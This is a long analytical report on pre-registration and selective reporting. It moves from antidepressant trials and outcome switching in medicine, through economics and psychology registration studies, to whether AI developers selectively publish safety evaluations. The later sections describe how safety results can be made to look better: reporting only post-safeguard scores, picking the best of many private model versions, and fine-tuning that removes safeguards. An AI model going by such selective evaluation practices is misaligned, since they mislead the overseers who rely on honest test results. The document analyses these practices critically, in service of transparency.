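The study's list of trials also shows which had a number in a public registry. Of the 15 negative trials, 8 had one, and all 8 were published in journals, 6 of them transparently. The other 7 had no number, and 6 of them were never published. This is what one would expect if registration makes it harder for a trial to go unpublished. But the numbers are small, and the trials without a number may be older, from a time when companies hid bad results more freely. Companies might also have registered only the trials they expected to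 publish.

The two registered trials that did mislead readers show a gap in what registries record. Both tested desvenlafaxine, and neither found a significant benefit. The company published them together in one article, a practice that *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* examines across antidepressants. Even when pooled, the trials showed a benefit of 0.10 standard deviations under the planned method, which could easily have been chance. The article reached significance because it also changed how it handled patients who had dropped out. The combined result was in the abstract, but the separate results didn't appear until the fifth page of the results section. A reader who checked the registered outcomes might have noticed nothing wrong, because the registry items that Kaplan and Irvin list don't include the method of analysis.

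Turner, Cipriani and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but they acknowledge that it might have happened anyway, given the lawsuits over antidepressants, the publicity about hidden trials, and a scorecard that ranks companies on transparency. The newer trials were also three times as large, and a large negative trial may be easier to publish than a small one. They cite other research that found less publication bias for heart disease and diabetes drugs after the 2007 act, but it covered only "pivotal" trials, and trials are often labeled pivotal after they succeed.

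The act required companies to register trials and report results, and journals were demanding registration over the same period, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of reporting results. It also provides little evidence about penalties, because the FDA had issued none. It covers only how benefits were reported. In earlier work on the older antidepressants, Turner's group had found that articles often reported serious side effects incompletely or inconsistently with the FDA's files. Side effects are the closer comparison for many AI safety tests, so it would be unwise to assume that their reporting improved as much.

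### Switching outcomes in public

Once a plan is public, anyone can compare it with the article. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, set out to do this for 323 trials in heart disease, rheumatology and gastroenterology. The trials were published in leading journals in 2008, three years after the editors' condition took effect. Only 147 of them (46%) had an adequate registration, meaning that the researchers had registered before the trial ended and had described the main outcome clearly. The rest had registered too late, too vaguely or not at all.

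Of the 147 adequately registered trials, 46 (31%) showed a discrepancy between the registered main outcome and the published one. Mathieu and colleagues could determine the direction of the change in 23 of them, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. Changes made for unrelated reasons should favour significance only about half the time, so the results probably influenced many of these changes.

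The rate is half the 62% that Chan and colleagues found in the Danish protocols, but this doesn't show that registration halved selective reporting. The Danish sample included trials in all kinds of journals, while Mathieu and colleagues studied trials in prestigious ones. A full protocol also contains more details to check against the published paper than a short registry entry does.

In October 2015, the COMPare project began trying to get such discrepancies corrected. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (*COMPare*, 2019) checked all 67 trials published over six weeks in five leading medical journals against their protocols or registry entries. All five journals officially supported proper reporting of outcomes. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of planned main outcomes and 55% of planned secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without disclosing this. The team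 considered 58 of the 67 trials (87%) faulty enough to write to the journal. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days, and some journals published none.

The 87% includes trials with only minor faults, such as a missing secondary outcome, so it isn't the share of trials with a false conclusion. Researchers can also have good reasons to change an outcome. COMPare objected that they hadn't disclosed the change, so readers couldn't judge the reason.

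These studies have no control group of journals without registration, so they can't show how much outcome switching there would be without it. They do show that making a plan public isn't enough to ensure that papers follow it. The editors had the article and could look up the plan, but they still let most of the discrepancies through. Their own rule also required them to refuse trials registered late, but Turner, Cipriani and colleagues report that many journals that claim to support the rule still publish trials that were registered late or not at all. The same researchers favour registered reports, in which a journal accepts a study based on its plan before the results exist, though the major medical journals have been slow to adopt them.

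### Results that never arrive

The duty to report results is easier to check, because a registry shows which trials are overdue. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre followed 4,209 trials that were due to report under US law (*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, 2020). Sponsors had submitted results by the one-year deadline for 41% of them, and on time or late for 64%. Compliance had stopped improving by mid-2018, only months after the first results were due.

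The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-commercial sponsors. This is evidence against the view that sponsors miss the deadline mainly to protect their profits. Till Bruckner, a researcher at Sweden's Karolinska Institute who campaigns for trial transparency, told The Good Men Project that public companies have an incentive to hide bad findings, but that reporting can also simply be overlooked. Large companies have staff for this paperwork, while a university researcher may have moved on to another job.

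A sponsor's motive for not reporting a result makes no difference to a patient who needs it, but it does affect how much the published record misleads. If sponsors forget good and bad results equally often, readers lose information but don't get a biased picture, whereas if they mostly forget the bad ones, treatments look better than they are, as happened with antidepressants. The percentages on late reporting don't show which is happening, because nobody can compare results that were never reported.

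The most recent US figure comes from the FDA, which announced in April 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law, and past their deadline, had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre's equivalent figure was 36%, so reporting may have improved somewhat. But the two studies may have identified the trials differently, and the FDA didn't state in its announcement how many trials it examined or over what period. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often", but the announcement included no figures on how many of the missing results were unfavourable.

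### A penalty the FDA has not used

U.S. law allows severe penalties. The FDA first sends a private warning called a pre-notice. If the sponsor doesn't act within 30 days, the agency can publish a notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days. After that, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020), the agency can seek up to $10,000 for all the violations in a single proceeding, plus $10,000 for each further day. A year's delay at that stage could cost about $3.7 million. FDA slides on the law also mention action against grant funding, injunctions and criminal prosecution.

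In practice, the FDA rarely issues a notice of noncompliance. Its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight notices by July 2026, the first from April 2021, and no penalties. The agency sent two more in October 2026, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*). Duchesnay had already received an FDA letter about potential noncompliance. That makes at least ten notices in under six years, although the FDA believes that more than 3,000 trials may be missing results. According to the Oxford tracker, uncollected fines had passed $5 billion by 2022, which Turner, Cipriani and colleagues cite as a sign of weak political will.

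The notices may have some effect even without fines. Six sponsors received a notice between April 2021 and December 2024, and the FDA's list records a response letter for each of them about four to ten months later. The agency takes corrective action into account when it considers a fine, so these sponsors may have avoided one by submitting their results. But hardly any sponsors receive a notice, so a sponsor that knows this can reasonably expect not to get one.

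On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to report results to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials. Nicholas DeVito, who led the 2020 study, told The Good Men Project that he and his colleagues had been asking for this, because simply letting people know might frighten enough of them into reporting. If many of them do report, it would suggest that a lot of the missing results were oversights. A sponsor deliberately hiding a bad result will care more about the fine. But the Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* may limit the FDA's power to fine sponsors through its own internal proceedings, according to MedPath's *FDA Increases Scrutiny on Clinical Trial Data Reporting*.

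Sponsors seem more likely to complete a study and publish the results when the regulator has asked for that particular study. The FDA approves some drugs on the understanding that the company will study them further once they are on sale. Companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published the great majority of the results, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, which summarises research from July 2026. These companies have a product on the market and a regulator that expects a specific answer. They may also be better organised than the average sponsor, so the FDA's leverage may not be the only reason for these results.

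### Blank results in Europe

The European figures are no better. In July 2026, campaign groups including Bruckner's TranspariMED published the first audit of the EU's new register. Pharmvestnik's *В Европе результаты половины КИ публикуют с нарушением правил раскрытия информации*, a Russian trade press report on the audit, states that sponsors had posted results on time for 49.6% of the trials and complete results for only 42%. A simple count of results would miss that some sponsors had uploaded only a document saying they were still processing the data, long after the 12-month deadline. Others had uploaded blank pages, or a description of the trial's design with no findings, which let them avoid being recorded as late. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, gives a slightly lower figure of 48% for results posted within the legal deadline.

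An automated check would count a sponsor that uploads a blank page as having met its duty to report. The European Medicines Agency and the national regulators responded with email reminders before each deadline, a system for finding trials with no report, better training materials, and a promise to publish compliance statistics by the end of the year. Bruckner said this left out two of the campaigners' requests. They wanted the register itself to show whether sponsors had met their deadlines, and someone to check the quality of its contents.

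## Which kinds of pre-registration worked in psychology and economics?

Psychologists and economists mostly pre-register by choice, and they have used light and strict versions side by side. Researchers can compare these versions to see which features of a plan make a difference.

The least demanding kind of pre-registration is a short dated entry in a registry. The American Economic Association (AEA) opened a registry in 2013 for randomised trials, in which researchers decide by chance who gets, say, a cash grant or a training course. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) call the registry's required fields "skeletal". Researchers can attach a detailed analysis plan, and about half do, but nobody vets it or sets a minimum standard.

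An analysis plan lists the hypotheses, the outcome measures, the rules for cleaning the data and the statistical model. Psychologists generally mean such a plan when they call a study pre-registered. Economists may mean only the short registry entry, and Brodeur and colleagues suspect that many readers don't know how little it requires.

The strictest form of pre-registration is the registered report, in which peer reviewers assess the plan and the journal accepts the study in principle before anyone knows the results (*Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports*, 2021).

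| Version | What researchers file | Who checks it before the results | Who compares it with the finished paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short entry | Dates, main outcomes, how they will randomise | Nobody | Reviewers or readers, if they choose to |
| Analysis plan | Hypotheses, measures, data cleaning, statistical model | Usually nobody | Reviewers or readers, if they choose to |
| Registered report | A full study plan, submitted to a journal | Peer reviewers and editors, who can ask for changes | The journal, before it publishes the results |

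Reviewers seldom choose to look at a study's registered plan. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. It also cites a study of papers in the PLOS journals, which suggests that very few editors and reviewers looked at the plans.

### Short entries and analysis plans in economics

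Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. In 83 cases, the researchers had registered the trial before it ended, and 44 of those registrations included an analysis plan.

Economists usually call a result statistically significant if the estimated effect is at least 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If researchers keep trying analyses until one gives a significant result, or journals reject results that fall just short, too many published results will lie just above 1.96 and too few just below. Brodeur and colleagues counted the results on either side of 1.96. The share above it differed by about 2 percentage points between researchers who had pre-registered their studies and those who hadn't, which could easily be chance.

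They also estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one. A ratio of 1 would mean that significance made no difference.

| Trials | Articles | How many times likelier a significant result was to be published |
|---|---|---|
| Not pre-registered | 231 | 1.67 |
| Pre-registered | 83 | 1.65 |
| Pre-registered without an analysis plan | 39 | 2.09 |
| Pre-registered with an analysis plan | 44 | 1.38 |

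So registration had a visible benefit only when it came with a plan. Among results near the 5% significance threshold, the share that were just significant was also about 10 percentage points lower for studies with a plan than for those with only a short registry entry. Brodeur and colleagues found no such difference at the looser 10% threshold, but they think economists care most about the 5% one.

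The trials with only a short entry look worse than the unregistered ones (2.09 versus 1.67), though with 39 articles the difference may be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some researchers may file a minimal entry to gain credibility without restricting their later choices.

Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference between trials with plans and unregistered trials in the share of results just above the significance threshold. Part of the apparent benefit of a plan may therefore come from comparing trials that had one with an unusually poor group, the registered trials without plans. The comparison with unregistered trials was exploratory, because Brodeur and colleagues had not included it in their own registered plan.

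Short registry entries don't seem to work better when researchers file them before the trial starts. Only 29 of the 314 articles came from trials registered that early, and their results still clustered just above the significance threshold.

### Vague outcomes and missing sample sizes

Many registrations in economics were too vague to restrict the researchers much. Some listed "health outcomes" instead of something specific like the rate of cardiac arrests, or "female empowerment" without any measure of it. About a third of the results in the 83 pre-registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention, and eight of the articles had no registered outcome among their main results.

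Results concerned a registered outcome slightly more often when the registration was vague (74%) than when it was specific (68%). This is expected, since almost anything medical counts as a health outcome. Simply counting matches between plans and papers would therefore give vague plans higher scores.

Registering specific outcomes did not clearly reduce the excess of results just past the threshold for statistical significance. Publication bias was highest (1.90) for unregistered results in articles with vague registrations. For registered outcomes with specific descriptions, it was slightly lower, at 1.71.

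Discussing statistical power seemed to matter more. Power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size, and it depends largely on the sample size. Significant results were 1.38 times more likely to be published than null results when the registration discussed power, and 1.77 times more likely when it didn't. However, the number of results near the significance threshold didn't differ between the two groups. Researchers who explain why their sample is large enough may find it easier to publish a null result, because it is harder to dismiss as the product of a small study.

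### Registered reports

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 psychology registered reports they had found by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Researchers often aim for a sample large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time. If all psychologists did this and all their hypotheses were true, about 80% of papers would support their hypothesis. A rate of 96% is hard to reach honestly unless psychologists use much larger samples and almost all their hypotheses are true.

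Registered reports limit selective reporting in two ways. Authors can't easily change the main hypothesis or the analysis after a disappointing result, because reviewers have already seen both. They also don't need a positive result, because the journal has already agreed to publish. With an ordinary pre-registered plan, a null result can still go unpublished, because the researcher can abandon the paper or the journal can reject it.

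Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both plausibly explain part of the gap of 52 percentage points. Their comparison can't separate the two. The format also may not have caused the whole gap, because psychologists may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, such as earlier findings they want to retest, and these would fail more often in any format.

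### Authors who choose to register

The same objection applies to most research on pre-registration. Authors who register may be more careful, better funded or more sceptical than those who don't, so their papers might differ from other papers even if registration had no effect.

In economics, pre-registered trials differ from other trials in more than registration. Of the results from pre-registered trials, 54% appeared in the five most prestigious journals, compared with 20% of the results from other trials. Authors working alone were less likely to register. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for the journal, the year, the authors' universities and gender, and whether one of them edited a journal. These adjustments barely changed their findings, but they could not adjust for how careful the researchers were because they had no measure of it.

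If careful authors register more often, their papers should look better even when registration itself is useless. Papers with short entries didn't look better, so this objection does little to weaken the finding that short entries have no benefit. The objection is more serious for analysis plans, because authors who write one may be those who would have reported honestly anyway. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the link between plans and better reporting might disappear if journals made plans compulsory. The same concern applies to AI developers required to file a plan.

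*Scientific reform* concludes that causal claims about registered reports and pre-registration are "practically out of reach" because nobody could run the experiment that might settle them. The experiment it describes would randomly assign scientists to different publishing rules and follow their theories for years.

With that limitation, the evidence most favours the two distinctive features of registered reports: outsiders review the plan before there are results, and publication doesn't depend on the results. There is weaker support for a written analysis plan and a justified sample size. Naming specific outcomes has only slight statistical support, but without it nobody can tell whether researchers kept to the plan. The economics data give no support to a dated registry entry on its own.

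### The retracted paper on high replicability

In 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by Protzko and colleagues that seemed to offer direct evidence for these reforms. Over six years, several laboratories had discovered 16 effects and then tried to replicate them in new studies. According to *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), the paper reported that 86% of the replications succeeded and credited this to practices such as large samples and pre-registration. The Center for Open Science, which runs the Open Science Framework, announced the paper under the title *The reforms are working*. The center's executive director was a co-author.

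The project had no comparison group that worked without these practices, so it couldn't show that they caused the high replication rate. The researchers also wrote that they had pre-registered all confirmatory tests, replications and analyses. But Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer replied in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the project hadn't set out to study replicability, and that the researchers hadn't pre-registered their analyses of it.

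In *Of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2023) went through the project's public files. A 2018 plan described an analysis that ended up in the paper's appendix, and a 2019 plan listed exploratory analyses that weren't in the paper. Neither plan appeared to describe the main analysis of replicability.

The missing plan mattered because replicability can be measured in several ways. Protzko and colleagues counted a replication as successful if its result was significant and in the predicted direction, even if it disagreed with the original study. They also included laboratories' replications of their own findings. Both choices may be defensible, but without a plan, readers couldn't tell whether the authors made them before or after seeing the data.

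The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. It cited the false statements about pre-registration, measures and analyses chosen with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting. Hullman, who reviewed the paper for the investigation, writes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) that she also looked for the plans for the early pilot studies and found only a handful. Two peer reviewers had asked about the pilot studies before publication. The authors contested some of the objections, and the journal left them free to submit a new paper.

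Some of the best-known advocates of pre-registration had published a false claim about their own pre-registration, and peer review hadn't stopped it. The public files helped outsiders expose it, but this took months of unpaid work on a paper that had attracted unusual attention.

### When a deviation is legitimate

Willroth and Atherton (2024) report in *Best Laid Plans* that researchers rarely follow a pre-registered plan exactly, and that psychologists either don't disclose most deviations or disclose them unsystematically.

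Franco and colleagues, cited by Brodeur and colleagues, compared published papers with the records of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a programme that runs survey experiments for academics. About 40% of the studies didn't report all their experimental conditions, and about 70% didn't report every outcome in the questionnaire. Some researchers may have left these out only to save space, but a psychologist who measures ten outcomes and reports only the three that worked misleads readers in much the same way as a medical researcher who switches outcomes.

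Some deviations improve a study. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, discusses five reasons for them, which might look like this in a test of an AI model:

- an unforeseen event, such as a server crash
- an error in the plan, such as a wrong entry in the marking key
- missing information, such as no rule for counting refusals
- an assumption that turns out to be false, for example that the runs are independent
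- a failed background hypothesis, for example that the model's tools worked.

Lakens asks researchers to judge each deviation from the pre-registered plan by how it affects the validity of the conclusion and the severity of the test, meaning its ability to expose a false claim. For example, correcting a marking key that wrongly counts some safe answers as dangerous makes the conclusion more valid. The test stays about as severe if the testers recheck every question. But if they recheck only the answers marked dangerous, they will find only the errors that lowered the model's score, and a dangerous model becomes more likely to pass.

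According to the PsychArchives page *Update your preregistration*, researchers who haven't yet had access to the data can file a new version with a new date, and the old version stays on record. Once they have had access, they should report any change as a deviation when they submit the paper, and PsychArchives recommends attaching a structured list. A change made before the data exist can't be a response to the results, so it needs less justification.

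### Comparing plans with papers by software

Cummins and colleagues built RegCheck, a free program that makes it easier to compare a paper with its pre-registered plan. The user supplies both documents and chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome. The software divides the documents into short passages and finds the ones most relevant to each item. A language model then compares the passages and returns one of three verdicts: deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. By default, it assesses each item separately so that a mistake about one doesn't affect the next. RegCheck's report quotes the original text so that the user can check each verdict.

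Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. The registered main outcome is the average change in a measure of blood sugar, but the paper reports the share of patients who got below a target level. RegCheck marks this as a deviation. It also detects that the minimum kidney function for taking part changed from 30 to 45 mL/min, which a tired reviewer could easily miss. When it can't find a registered secondary outcome in the paper, it returns "insufficient evidence", because the result might be in a supplement. The user has to look for it and decide whether any of the deviations matter.

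RegCheck has no accuracy figures yet. Cummins and colleagues say it seems very accurate in their informal use but warn that it can miss real deviations and flag false ones. They plan to test it on artificial documents with known inconsistencies and on real documents that several people have also compared. The second test is difficult because experts often disagree about what counts as a deviation.

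Better software wouldn't fix vague plans. Cummins and colleagues note that many registrations contain too little detail for a researcher to deviate from them. If a plan lists only "health outcomes", a program could correctly find no deviation in a paper that reports whichever health outcome happened to improve.

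## Do AI developers present safety evidence selectively?

Critics who accuse AI developers of selective presentation may mean that developers publish little about safety, that their documents leave out the choices behind the results, or that they pick results because they look good. Plenty of evidence supports the first two claims, though much of it is partial or dated. Pre-registration is designed to address the third, but the best evidence for that claim comes from a ranking of chatbots by how much people like their answers, which has little to do with safety.

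### How much developers publish

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, published a count of safety results from nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, which had released 857 models between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to The Indian Express, 31 of the models (3.6%) had a published safety result that a reader could match to that model, and nine (1.1%) had one by the time they launched. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813.

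The percentages depend partly on the counting rules, which Arab48 describes. The researchers looked for a number or a substantive conclusion on topics such as harmful output, dangerous abilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). They didn't count general statements that a company had tested its model, and they didn't apply a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that published results for its flagship and none for nine smaller versions would score one in ten. The total also includes 116 research models. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety, and said a missing result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. DeepSeek, for instance, says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks.

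The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for dangerous abilities across hacking, biology and loss of control. This finding doesn't depend on how the firm counted versions.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety documents for some of their major launches, so they would probably do better. The closest figures from 2026 are for AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks with little human help. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related fields, and only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Nearly all the agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so the agents' developers may be relying on the underlying model's system card. But an agent that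 can open files and run programs can do damage that the model couldn't do in a chat window.

Even when a developer publishes a document, it may contain little about safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, a broader and often shorter kind of document than a system card. More than 90% covered the technical categories, but the categories most relevant to safety often appeared in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that cards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, often warn that the model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or failure.

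*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked the public documents of 14 popular image and video generators for any mention of child sexual abuse material. Several, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no model card. Among those that did, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety. The other companies may well have safeguards that they haven't described.

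### Results from before or after the safeguards

A developer can test a model before adding safeguards, which shows what the model is able to do, or afterwards, which shows what an ordinary user can get it to do. If the developer reports only the later test, readers may miss a dangerous ability because the model refused to use it. Readers who see only the earlier test can't tell whether the safeguards work.

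*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) compared what six developers had published, mostly about models from 2024.

| Developer and model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether the model crossed set thresholds | Nothing |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Nothing | Results, but no refusal rates |
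| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which didn't say which version Meta had tested | The same sentence |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | Nothing | A brief check of harmful requests |
| DeepSeek, V3 | Nothing | Nothing |

Google's omission mattered in practice because Google then let customers train Gemini 1.5 further on any data they liked, which Bowen and colleagues say made it trivial to remove the safeguards. The missing result therefore described the model a determined customer could end up with.

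These gaps don't always make the developer look better. Anthropic published results that tend to make a model look more dangerous, but left out results that would have shown whether its safeguards held. It also didn't report how often the version it called "low-refusal" still refused, so some of that version's scores may have been too low. OpenAI's o1 card shows that a developer can report both kinds of result.

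### Scoring the reports against a checklist

The STREAM standard for reporting chemical and biological tests covers everything from the number of questions to how the developer interpreted the score. It rates the report rather than the test, so a full report of a poor test can get a high rating.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Across the three reports, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met at least once, but the descriptions of individual tests met far fewer. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-described tests, the Opus 4 report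 met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

None of the three met the remaining seven criteria. One of these requires the developer to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it pre-registered this. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, and OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither report explained what combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating. Another criterion is a full account of elicitation. Without one, readers can't tell whether a model did poorly because it lacks a capability or because the developer didn't test it well enough.

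A developer's choice of test format can hide a difference between models if the developer doesn't discuss it. OpenAI tested o3 on multiple-choice questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, each with a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio, the organisation that wrote the test, later made the models find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI wasn't ignoring it. OpenAI named the format in its report but didn't explain how it might affect the comparison.

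All three researchers also helped write STREAM, so they were scoring reports against their own standard. The reports also predate that standard. To keep the scoring fair, two of the researchers scored most of the tests separately, and the team sent its verdicts to the developers' safety teams for comment. But three reports from one season, on one kind of risk, can't represent the industry in 2026.

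Researchers disagree about whether reporting has improved. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites analyses that found reports of outside audits were becoming less detailed, and says that system cards often mention outside testers without explaining what they did. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on much more than safety, gave them an average of 40 out of 100 in 2025. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) says that the average for leading developers had fallen by 9 points in a year.

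Carro and colleagues report that when system cards give a reason for choosing a benchmark, it is mainly that the benchmark is popular. Yet developers choose quite different tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Developers could have good reasons for these differences, but readers who don't know the reasons can't rule out that developers chose tests for convenience.

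Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the claims that matter most are the hardest to check. A developer that reports a score on a general knowledge test often releases the questions too, but it may conclude that a model poses little risk to society without giving a method that anyone could repeat. This is their judgement of typical practice, not a count, but it fits the STREAM results, in which developers usually gave scores without saying what evidence would have overturned their conclusions.

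### Testing 27 versions before a launch

None of the evidence so far shows that a developer left something out because it looked bad. Showing that requires seeing the developer's unpublished results, or at least knowing that they exist. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that unpublished results exist for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models on performance, not safety. Visitors type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model.

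Some companies could enter unnamed versions of a model, look at the scores and publish only the score they liked. Singh and colleagues examined public comparisons collected between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, all tested in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including the site's separate ranking for models that handle images brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private versions from university laboratories.

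In a test of how much a company could gain by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best score, two identical copies of a model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gap, but a company that publishes the higher score still benefits from it. If these are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

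LMArena, which runs the site, thinks the problem is much smaller. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and says the gain shrinks to zero as new visitors vote. That is plausible for the part of the gain that comes from luck, which more votes would reduce. But new votes would confirm the part that comes from choosing a version whose style voters prefer. LMArena regards that part as a benefit, because it helps companies find their best model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent about the size of the gain, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

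Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on the same ranking, although others are at universities. They never saw the private scores. Their study shows that Meta had many results to choose from and no duty to publish them all, but it does not show that the published version had the best score.

A developer could similarly test 27 versions of a model for knowledge of biological weapons and report the lowest score. If it released that version, luck would make the score a little too low, but the developer would at least have picked one of its safer models. If it released a different version, the score would describe a model that nobody uses. OpenAI has been criticized for a milder form of this problem, because it ran some safety tests on near-final versions of o1 instead of the one it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told CNBC that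 the later changes were too minor to need new tests, but acknowledged that OpenAI could have explained the difference more clearly.

In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues wrote that the kind of selection seen on leaderboards might arise in safety testing in the future. But they counted one existing practice, reporting only the results obtained with safeguards on, as selective disclosure.

An omission from Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closer to the third claim. The report compared the model's chemical and biological scores with those of earlier Gemini models and found it somewhat ahead. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The expert scores had all been published by April 2025, two months before Google's report, and both OpenAI and Anthropic quoted expert scores for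 the virology test. So Google left out an available comparison that would have made its model look considerably more dangerous. The comparison doesn't show why Google left it out, and the reason may have been innocent. On the virology test, for example, the experts had answered a harder version of the questions than Gemini had.

### Bad news that developers did publish

Developers can point to unfavourable results that they have published or allowed others to publish. In 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyber risk and approved METR's unflattering post about GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio says it has published findings on GPT-5.5 and other models independently of the developers. In one report, on two pre-release versions of a model, SecureBio concluded that their potential to help experts plan sophisticated attacks "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

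Anthropic has committed to publishing risk reports with as few redactions as possible and to giving outside reviewers a private version. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider its disclosures about Claude Mythos Preview an example of the most cooperative practice they could find, although key sections of the public risk report were redacted. Since May 2025, OpenAI has published safety results on a web page that it describes as a "snapshot" and not a full account of its testing.

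These examples show that developers publish some unfavorable results, but they can't show how many are missing. Some unfavorable results are published even where selection is severe, as happened with antidepressants.

Companies also give reasons for holding information back. In one safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company promises to publish relevant evaluations while taking care not to help anyone do harm or reveal commercially sensitive information. Reed and colleagues accept that details of elicitation could help attackers or competitors, and that published questions may end up in the training data of later models, which would spoil the test. McCaslin and colleagues describe teams that test models and write reports under intense pressure from commercial launch dates. The Chinese figures partly fit time pressure as an explanation,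 since 22 of the 31 models with a safety result got it only after launch.

These reasons justify some omissions better than others. A question about growing a virus may be too dangerous to publish, and a set of prompts may be a trade secret. But it's hard to see how an attacker could use the number of times a developer ran a test, or the fact that it ran four others. A rushed team could add this information a month later. Developers could still give the dangerous details to an independent body that vouches for them, as STREAM recommends.

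### Nobody outside has the full record

No outside body holds a full record of a developer's AI tests like the one the drug regulator held for antidepressant trials, so the rate of selective reporting is unknown and could be low.

Some government bodies hold part of the record of safety evaluations. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, by the time five leading American developers had agreed to early testing in 2026. But these are mostly CAISI's own tests, and developers take part voluntarily. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, combined its own results with those Z.ai had chosen to report. CAISI could check the published results against its own, but it had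 no list of any unpublished ones.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that private evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" and possible conflicts of interest with the companies whose models they assess. Bowen and colleagues found that in 2024 most of these evaluators saw only the versions of the models with safeguards.

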